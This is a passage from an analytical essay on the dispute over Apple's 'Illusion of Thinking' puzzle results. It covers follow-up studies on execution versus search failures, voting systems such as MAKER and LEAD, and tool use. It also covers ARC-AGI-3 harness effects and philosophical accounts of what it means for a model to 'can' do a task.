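|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% |

Dziri and colleagues had used a similar argument against transformers in *Faith and Fate*. Opus and Lawsen object that it treats a model as unable to notice its own limitations and adapt to them. Their objection is a fair warning about the theory, but a model writing the final list of moves cannot take one back, and the grading program rejects the whole list if any move is wrong.

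The simplest form of this explanation, a constant error rate per move, does not match Apple's results. Claude was almost perfect on five disks, as it would be with an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that accuracy, it would also solve eight disks 77% of the time. But from eight disks on, almost none of the solutions it worked through in its chain of thought were correct, so its error rate per move must have risen sharply as the tower grew.

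The positions of the first mistakes support the same conclusion. If every move carried the same risk, adding disks to the bottom of the tower would barely change when the first mistake occurs. At 99% accuracy per move, failed attempts would go wrong at move 79 on average with eight disks and at about move 100 with ten. The averages differ because an eight-disk attempt ends after 255 moves, so it can't include later mistakes. The reported positions were around 40 and 100. Treated as averages, they imply an accuracy of about 97.5% per move on the smaller tower and 99% on the larger one, the opposite of what we would expect if more disks made each move harder. With 15 disks the pattern reversed, and models sometimes failed before move 50.

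Apple's researchers concluded that the models did not apply one method consistently at every size. The numbers support this conclusion, although "around 40" and "around 100" are rough figures that may mix several models. Chan's replication may explain part of the inconsistency. At eight disks, Claude was still working through the puzzle, while at ten it listed moves without reasoning through them, so the two sizes tested different behavior. Listing moves this way may even keep to the rules for longer, since in the largest puzzles the standard models sometimes got further before their first mistake than the reasoning models did.

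Some critics had blamed the failures on random token selection, which will sometimes produce a poor token in a list of thousands. In reply, Apple's researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token.

| Puzzle | Collapse with normal randomness | Collapse at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 9 disks | 8 disks |
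| Blocks World | 30 blocks | 4 blocks |

R1 did worse without randomness, so unlucky picks were not the main cause of its failures. This doesn't refute the argument about accumulating mistakes, since the most probable token can also be wrong. The test is also weak because Apple's Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle for each number of disks. The 25 responses at temperature zero should therefore be nearly identical, and a score of zero may reflect one mistake repeated 25 times.

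Removing the randomness did not prevent a collapse, but in Blocks World it moved the collapse from 30 blocks to 4. The researchers nevertheless say that it did not change the collapse. Since one setting moved it so far, the puzzle size at which the collapse occurs can hardly be a fixed property of the model.

### Six pairs and a boat for three

The June version also included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can cross. Wherever there are agents, every actor present must be with their own agent, so whenever there are agents on both banks, everyone must be in complete pairs. At most three agents can make the first crossing together, which puts at most three complete pairs on the far bank. Somebody has to row back, and only a complete pair can do so without breaking the rule or undoing the progress, which leaves two pairs there. Each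 later trip adds one pair and each return removes one, until the boat can take all the remaining agents at once. It holds three, so the largest solvable puzzle has 2 + 3 = 5 pairs.

Apple's simulator gave the models zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, which were impossible to solve. No choice of test conditions can justify that, and a search program would have found the mistake before any model was tested. In the revised paper, the researchers used only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They write that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable for testing planning. Oddly, they do not say plainly that the larger puzzles in the original paper were impossible.

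Opus and Lawsen go too far in the other direction when they claim that the models received zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles had no solution. They give no example of a model recognizing this, and the claim is doubtful as a general description because o1-preview had failed to identify most of Valmeekam and colleagues' impossible Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

Apple's main reply on River Crossing is strong. The models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves, so accuracy had already reached zero before the puzzles became impossible. Neither token limits nor accumulated errors explain the failure at this size. Eleven short moves take a couple of hundred tokens, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle about 90% of the time. Claude, however, produced valid moves only up to about the fourth. In Checker Jumping, the models similarly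 collapsed at four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves to solve.

The researchers published one chain of thought for River Crossing with just two pairs. The model rejected several good moves because it wrongly judged that they broke the rule. It then accepted a move that did break it, in which an actor met a rival agent on the far bank, and described its solution as perfect. The standard River Crossing prompt includes a correct solution for two pairs as a format example, so with that prompt the model could have copied the answer. More room would not have helped much, because the model was misjudging the rule it had to check.

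A model managed a hundred moves of one puzzle but only four of River Crossing. Apple's researchers suspected that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had not memorized them. That seems unlikely for three pairs, because the classic missionaries and cannibals puzzle has three of each and nearly the same rules.

The comment offers a better reason, which is that the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi requires no search. The smallest disk moves one peg further in a fixed direction on every other move, and in between there is only one legal move that doesn't involve it. River Crossing does require search, because several different groups could get into the boat at each step, and a choice that looks safe may lead to a dead end.

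Opus and Lawsen are right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, but this point also counts against the claim in their title. If the models failed an 11-move puzzle because it required search and careful checking of a rule, then they failed at something most people would call reasoning, and they had plenty of room to do it.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

In the comment's only experiment, Opus and Lawsen asked models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens each. They don't give the number of attempts or any percentages, and they say they could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical test. They also describe the four as the same models Apple had tested, although only Claude 3.7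 Sonnet was in both experiments.

Despite these faults, the result is easy to believe, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. For the same reason, writing it shows less than the comment claims, since a model can recall the program without being able to carry out its steps. Asking for a program also changes the task as well as the length of the answer, because the computer that runs the program does the 32,767 moves.

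The two sides' experiments are compatible. Apple found that accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt included the algorithm. Critics of the claim that this showed a general weakness pointed out that the same result would be expected if the models already knew the algorithm. Apple's researchers then repeated the test on Checker Jumping, whose algorithm the models probably knew less well and whose solutions are much shorter. Again, providing the algorithm didn't help. This answered the objection well and suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out the steps. The program test doesn't contradict that finding, because it didn't require the models to write out the steps.

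Critics also asked why the models had no tools, since a model with a code interpreter could write and run a program and report the moves. Apple's researchers compared this to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. The researchers would see value in tools for problems where no standard program exists and the model has to work one out.

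Ruling out tools was a reasonable condition for testing what a model can do by itself. But the exam example supports Apple less than it seems to, because a teacher interested in understanding would give most of the marks for a correct general method, which the models could supply, and would not ask for 1,023 nearly identical steps. Apple's researchers also asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably perform a sequence of steps. The models in the comment's test, however, wrote a correct program for a task far longer than any they could carry out step by step, so the ability to write a program does not simply depend on the ability to perform its steps.

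The researchers also did not give the puzzles to people. VentureBeat's reporter asked them about this and had received no answer by the time of publication. Chan writes that he would use a script, because he could almost certainly not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and that by the logic of Apple's paper he would lack general reasoning too. Marcus had anticipated this objection in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, arguing that people often fail because they run out of memory, but that this does not excuse a machine with gigabytes of it. But those gigabytes mostly hold the model's weights. The model's working notes are the tokens it writes, which Apple limited. A comparison with people would still need to give them paper, since the models could write things down.

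Marcus reports in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that his essay drew more than 150,000 readers, and The Guardian published an adaptation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the Apple paper got far more attention than it deserved. It looked to him like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose weaknesses in language models, and he cared more about what the models could usefully do, especially with tools. Marcus was asking whether a language model alone could ever become a general intelligence, which he expected to be as reliable as a computer. Chan answered that a model with a code interpreter is already that reliable on such puzzles, and asked why anyone should judge the model without one. Testing more models on the Tower of Hanoi would not settle whether they should be judged with or without a code interpreter.

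## What happened when the puzzle tests were run under other conditions?

The exchange over Apple's puzzles left four possible reasons for the accuracy collapse. The answer might not fit within the output limit, or the model might abandon the puzzle because it predicts a long answer. The model might have the right method but make mistakes in carrying it out (a failure of execution), or it might not find the right moves (a failure of search). Several groups have since rerun the puzzles, or similar tests, under other conditions. Their results suggest that the models they tested failed mostly in execution on the Tower of Hanoi and mostly in search on River Crossing.

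### A few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the obstacle, asking for a few moves at a time should remove it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves, continuing from where the previous moves had ended. Each tower size from 3 to 10 disks had ten trials. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, roughly where Apple's researchers had seen the collapse.

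The output limit can't explain these failures, because every reply was short. But the model still has to get the same number of moves right when the answer is split. At 99% accuracy per move, it would have about a 45% chance of failing all ten trials with eight disks. The researchers attribute the failures to the structure of the puzzle, but small errors in execution would produce much the same result.

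Gemini also used more tokens per request as the towers grew, then fewer once they were too big for it to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think it gave up on puzzles it judged to be out of reach. So even when each reply is short, the model may still fail because it is unwilling to try, since it is still given the number of disks.

They also had two models take turns, each continuing from the other's latest moves. This worked less well, and trouble started at only four disks, which take 15 moves. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without finishing. The models kept using many tokens, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the failures.

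### Why a hundred pairs can be easier than five

The same study tested River Crossing only on solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled with four pairs and a boat for three, and even more with five pairs.

With a boat for four, two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Nobody ever leaves their partner, so the rule about rival agents never matters. Each round trip gains one pair, and *n* pairs need 2*n* − 3 trips, or 197 for 100 pairs. A boat for three holds only one complete pair, which would have to row straight back, so the solver has to split pairs up. This is one solution for five pairs:

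| Trip | In the boat | On the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, across | 3 actors | 3 actors |
| 2, back | 1 actor | 2 actors |
| 3, across | 2 actors | 4 actors |
| 4, back | 1 actor | 3 actors |
| 5, across | The agents of those 3 actors | 3 pairs |
| 6, back | 1 pair | 2 pairs |
| 7, across | The other 3 agents | 5 agents, 2 actors |
| 8, back | 1 actor | 5 agents, 1 actor |
| 9, across | 3 actors | 5 agents, 4 actors |
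| 10, back | 1 actor | 5 agents, 3 actors |
| 11, across | 2 actors | 5 pairs |

Trip 6 looks like a mistake, because it brings back a pair that had already crossed. The only other legal choice is to undo trip 5. A solver who avoids apparent setbacks will get stuck there, although the whole solution takes just 11 trips. The number of pairs and the number of moves both rank this puzzle as far easier than the one with 100 pairs. They measure how much there is to carry out, but not how hard it is to find. (The paper says that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions, but by its own rule they have none.)

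Gemini's success with 100 pairs is also evidence that models don't generally avoid writing long lists. Gemini had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat. These presumably included the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, so even in 2025 that failure may not have applied to all reasoning models.

### Letting a program keep track of the disks

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used a program to track the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so models didn't have to remember where every disk was, as they would when writing out a solution. The program let a model move one disk at a time with a tool, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played with up to eight disks, without the long chains of thought that their reasoning versions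 produce.

The models' accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They began returning to earlier positions, where they often repeated what they had done before. With eight disks, this happened about 40% of the time. The program had prevented illegal moves and removed the need to remember the position, so the results suggest that the models didn't know which move to make.

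Su and colleagues suspect that writing the whole list is easier because a model can reproduce a solution it has memorized. That would explain why extra help lowered the scores. But they ran each test only once, on two models that were not reasoning at length, so the study is weak evidence about the reasoning models in the original dispute.

### Supplying the plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no search. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to many five-letter words. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "bread" is 41 and "chair" is −17, the total after both is 24. The prompt supplies the plan and all the facts, so any mistake is an execution error.

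Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate does not fully explain the failures.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written themselves, containing a chosen share of errors. Very large models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns if the earlier answers were all correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text as it began, so a text full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that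 could think before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in a single response. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. At an accuracy of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Small differences in accuracy per step can produce differences this large. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model will finish in half its attempts from 69 to 693.

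Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested also failed at execution, since they followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing, where Claude went wrong after about four moves. Self-conditioning is a less certain explanation of Apple's results, because thinking removed it in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But the thinking models in that experiment had only their earlier answers in context, not the reasoning behind them. The models Apple tested had all their earlier reasoning in context, including any mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show whether that affected them.

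### A million moves without a mistake

If execution is the problem, catching mistakes as they occur should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. Their system, MAKER, repeats these steps for every move:

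1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program throws the reply away if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It repeats the same request until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It accepts that answer and uses the new position for the next move.

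Each request starts fresh, without the model's earlier reasoning or a long history of moves. The system made no mistakes in the entire solution.

To see why voting works so well, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by *k*. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has *k* more wrong than right. The first is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely, and the right answer wins with probability

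*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For a task of *s* moves, the probability of getting them all right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each vote is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, we would expect about 1.08 mistakes, with about a 34% chance of none. Requiring a lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect solution to about 99%.

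| Lead required | 90% accuracy per vote | 99% accuracy per vote | 99.9% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | Practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | Practically 0 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake in about one in 1,000 short replies, so a lead of three was enough. The error rate was around 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens, so the system discarded long replies.

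The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every move, which was nearly true. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full solution, one move took 18 votes. In some of the wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg, although disk 2 was on top.

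Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves, and their program stored the position, counted the votes and rejected suspicious replies. They also supplied the strategy, to separate execution from finding a method. The strategy works for any even number of disks. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Unlike LLM-Modulo, the system had no checker that could determine whether a move was correct.

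This is strong evidence that a language model's small errors don't have to ruin a very long task. But GPT-4.1 mini didn't solve the tower by itself, and at ten tokens per move the solution would be far too long for any single response. In an early test of a more general system, model agents also divided the problem themselves. With enough voting, they multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy.

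### When most of the votes are wrong

MAKER changed several conditions at once, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered most. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave every model the strategy and varied only how the work was divided. The models either wrote the whole solution in one response, went as far as they could and then restarted from the new position, or made one move per call. One move per call generally worked best on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Since the model and the strategy stayed the same, that gain came from how the work was divided. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

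Voting then worked well for the Tower of Hanoi, where no move was very hard. In tests of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on puzzles with up to 12 disks, the error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. More voting makes an error on those moves more likely. If 40% of the votes are right, then under the formula the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and only 8% when it is six.

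The models usually chose the right move even there, but then wrote down the new board incorrectly. When a move joined a checker to a long row of the same color, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. These are execution mistakes, but they may have more to do with copying a row of identical letters than with the puzzle. The researchers suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, but they did not test this.

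Their remedy, LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they differ, LEAD prompts it for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a majority vote among the rest on the next move. The model may get a position wrong when it starts there but right when it reaches it from an earlier position. The table shows how often each method solved Checker Jumping.

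| Model and checkers of each color | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 checkers of each color but never those with 15 or 17. Here too, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with size, probably because the boards that the model miscounts occur only at some sizes. LEAD gets past these boards but uses far more tokens. For the 195 moves of the puzzle with 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting.

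### Running the program

Another way to avoid execution errors is to let a computer carry out the steps. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested more recent models with and without the ability to run code. The models had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time, rather than solve the original puzzles. Each prompt contained the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and the model had to say which three of 12 inputs made up the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

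The model first has to work out the known terms' effect on each example and cancel it. It can then identify the next term. Only the first step gets longer as the number of known terms grows. With 255 terms, about half are active in a typical example, so the model has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms across the 32 examples.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
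|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more attempts by Sol at the last size ended in server errors.)

The models could work out a method, since they wrote programs that worked. A further test with two small Qwen3 models showed that the benefit came from running the code, not just from having it. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers gave it the next step with the program and its output still in view, but no ability to run code. Accuracy was no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise the answer.

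These results fit the earlier finding that models could write a program for 15 disks but not carry out the moves for ten. They support the explanation that models fail at carrying out the steps, but we can't tell from the scores whether Sol and Opus attempted thousands of small calculations and made mistakes, or avoided the work and guessed.

### Newer models in something like the original format

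*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) keeps closer to Apple's format but limits the size of each problem so that the answer fits within the model's output limit. For example, a model that can write 32,000 tokens gets at most eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and listing the moves for eight disks takes about 3,060 tokens. Across the 44 kinds of task, accuracy still fell sharply as the problems became harder, and GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower without tools. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation for such failures.

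Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran the newest close repeat of the original test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models up to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped quickly as the puzzles got larger, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

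Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models depend on brittle shortcuts, because real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But a model that follows the right method and makes rare mistakes would also get steeply worse as the tower grows, so a sudden drop could have either cause. The researchers define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply. Any falling curve has such a point, even if accuracy never reaches zero, as it did in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

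Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original puzzles with the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear at what puzzle size those models would fail, if at all. Willingness to continue is the least tested of the four explanations. *Lost in Context* (2026) has begun to study a related behavior it calls "context anxiety", using Tower of Hanoi prompts to examine how models estimate the effort a task will take.

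## When the conditions are written in, what disagreement is left?

Changing the conditions of the puzzle tests removed some failures and left others. The effect can be large even when the same organization gives the same test to the same model. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, ARC Prize, which designs AI benchmarks, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

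### One model with two scores

ARC Prize had used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model sees at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness had lowered the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations instead of cutting them, as the company does in its own products.

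| Model and games | Official harness | Reasoning kept, long conversations summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two harnesses measure different things. The official one compares models using the same minimal interface, while the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI has no reason to deny the 62.7%, and ARC Prize published the 99.9% itself. Two people who disagree about whether Astra has mastered these games could both be right, provided each names the harness.

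If "can" is relative to facts that speakers often leave unstated, as Lewis and Kratzer argued, people will sometimes contradict each other in words while agreeing about every result. This is the strongest argument for calling many capability disputes verbal. It fits the disputes over self-correction and over Kosinski's belief stories, where each side could accept the other's results.

Naming one condition may not be enough, because conditions affect each other. In the official harness, increasing Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the other harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none". In these games, more reasoning therefore helps Astra in the official harness but makes almost no difference in the other.

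### What people can still disagree about

Even if both sides accept every score, they may disagree about other matters.

| Disagreement about | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Would the strongest models of late 2026 list all the moves for ten disks without tools? | Running the test |
| Mechanism | Did GPT-4 work out what Sam believed about the popcorn bag, or complete a familiar story? | Altered stories, or a look inside the model |
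| Generality | Could Gemini 3.1 Pro plan in a domain invented after its training? | New problems |
| Credit | Did GPT-4 solve the block-stacking problems, or did GPT-4 and the plan checker VAL solve them together? | Removing a part, and agreeing what counts as the model |
| The use of "can" | Does success with a code tool count as being able to reason? | Reasons for using the word one way or the other |

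Disputes about facts are the easiest to recognize, because both sides can describe a test whose result would change somebody's mind. Disputes about mechanism are harder to recognize. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen every vase before and remembered which were genuine, or he may be sorting them by condition, which works only because the forgeries happen to be more worn.

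Their real example is BERT, an early Google language model that scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Researchers traced much of this success to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

The dispute about how Kevin and BERT get their answers is also about whether their success extends to new cases, since the rival explanations predict different results there. But people can disagree about how a model gets its answers and still agree about how widely it will succeed. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a strategy that works for any number of blocks, though it may well have retrieved that strategy from its training data. Harding and Sharadin accept that Kevin could detect forgeries if his shortcut gave the right answer for every vase.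 If two explanations predict the same answers in every case, no test of behavior can decide between them, and researchers would have to study what happens inside the model.

Credit for a result depends partly on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat even the software that picks each token as part of the test conditions. They describe this choice as largely a convention, guided by the principle that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every test of that model. Retained reasoning varies in ARC Prize's tests, so it is a condition there. Someone who has used Astra only in an OpenAI product that retains reasoning could reasonably count retained reasoning as part of Astra. They would then disagree with ARC Prize about what to credit for the 99.9%, but not about how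 Astra achieved it.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Suppose Rosa and Max are deciding which of their housemates should take a turn making dinner. Leo makes good meals from kits with measured ingredients and a recipe card, and he has never cooked anything else. Rosa says Leo can cook, and Max says he can't. They agree about everything Leo has done, and both expect he would be lost without a kit. The question still matters because whether Leo "can cook" will decide whether he gets a turn. Rosa might argue that his dinners feed everyone, and Max might argue that kits are expensive and sometimes arrive late.

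Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers argue about how best to use a word by using it in different ways, often without noticing. Against a common argument in ethics, they hold that two people can really disagree about whether something is "good" without meaning the same thing by "good", because they may be disagreeing about which meaning to adopt. They say that such a dispute may be about how to set "a contextual parameter", and the facts a speaker holds fixed when saying "can" are a parameter of this kind.

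People who disagree about whether a model with a code tool "can reason" often accept the same scores but use the word differently. In the test by Koplow and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always found the next term of a long hidden formula when it could run code, and almost never when it couldn't. One researcher may say that Sol can reason about such formulas because it worked out the method and wrote the program, leaving only routine steps to the computer. Another may deny this because people who hear that a model "can reason" will expect it to follow a long argument where no program can help.

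A verifier finds errors that the model may have missed, while a code tool carries out steps that the model has chosen. By Kambhampati's standard, which requires a system to establish that its answer is correct, GPT-4 and the verifier VAL together might count as reasoning in Blocksworld, while GPT-4 alone would not. Someone could therefore say without contradiction that a model with a code tool can reason and a model with a verifier can't, or the reverse.

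ARC Prize faced the same question when it let Astra run its own code in a third harness. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. It also points out that the people it tested had no code interpreter, which is a good reason not to compare their results directly with Astra's. But Astra deserves more credit for these results than GPT-4 does for plans that VAL checked, because Astra wrote its own tools.

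In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Teresa Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. The housemates show why someone might think so. Rosa could agree to reserve "can cook" for people who work without kits and still want Leo to take a turn, and the two could have the same quarrel without using the word "cook". Likewise, even with an agreement about the word "reason", ARC Prize would still have to decide which harness makes the fairer test.

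Some arguments about "reasoning" are about facts, not just what the word means. The researcher who denied that Sol could reason might change her mind if she learned that it had solved the same problems without code. If she would, her disagreement was at least partly about facts.

### Does the model succeed when it tries?

Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, whether or not the model has intentions. This definition is stricter than one that requires only reliable success under some conditions, which they reject because a model might succeed by accident. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57," and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct, but it isn't evidence that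 the model can add.

They offer a two-part practical test. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as asking for "the sum of" the numbers. The tester then discards the outputs that fail this test and counts how many of the rest are correct. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

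On this account, solved examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the intended task. A chain of thought, according to Harding and Sharadin, makes success more likely without changing what the model attempts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, so it may keep an ability it rarely shows.

The popcorn story illustrates the account. GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" both in the original version, where that was right, and in Ullman's version with a transparent bag, where it was wrong. Its answer stayed the same when a relevant detail of the story changed, so by this test its original answer was not an attempt to work out Sam's belief, and its success is no evidence either way about whether it can do so. This reconstructs Ullman's criticism well without relying on his presumption that machines lack theory of mind.

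The account has more trouble with the wrong answer. If GPT-3.5 answers "chocolate" whether or not Sam can see through the bag, its answer to the transparent version isn't an attempt either. The tester then discards an answer that Ullman counted as a failure. In the extreme case, a model could repeat the label in most altered stories and still score perfectly on the few answers that count as attempts.

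Harding and Sharadin partly foresee this problem. They warn against drawing conclusions about an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest examining its internal states in such cases. But the result depends on which changes the tester makes. GPT-4 usually gave the right answer when Kosinski changed the label or had Sam look inside the bag. It was tracking her belief by those tests, but mostly not by the test with Ullman's transparent container. Two people who accept the definition could therefore still disagree about which stories a fair test should include.

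Harding and Sharadin also raise a counterexample to their own definition. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most of us would say it had lost the ability. They answer that their definition could also require that the model be likely to take some action that would lead to the result.

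### Right once or right every time

Most tests report an average, but an average doesn't determine how often a model must succeed to count as able. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. It warns against treating a single wrong answer as a missing capability, since the cause may be random variation, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the answer.

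*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the occasional wrong answer much more weight. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and scored the same answers in several ways.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
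|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one right answer in a family | 100% |
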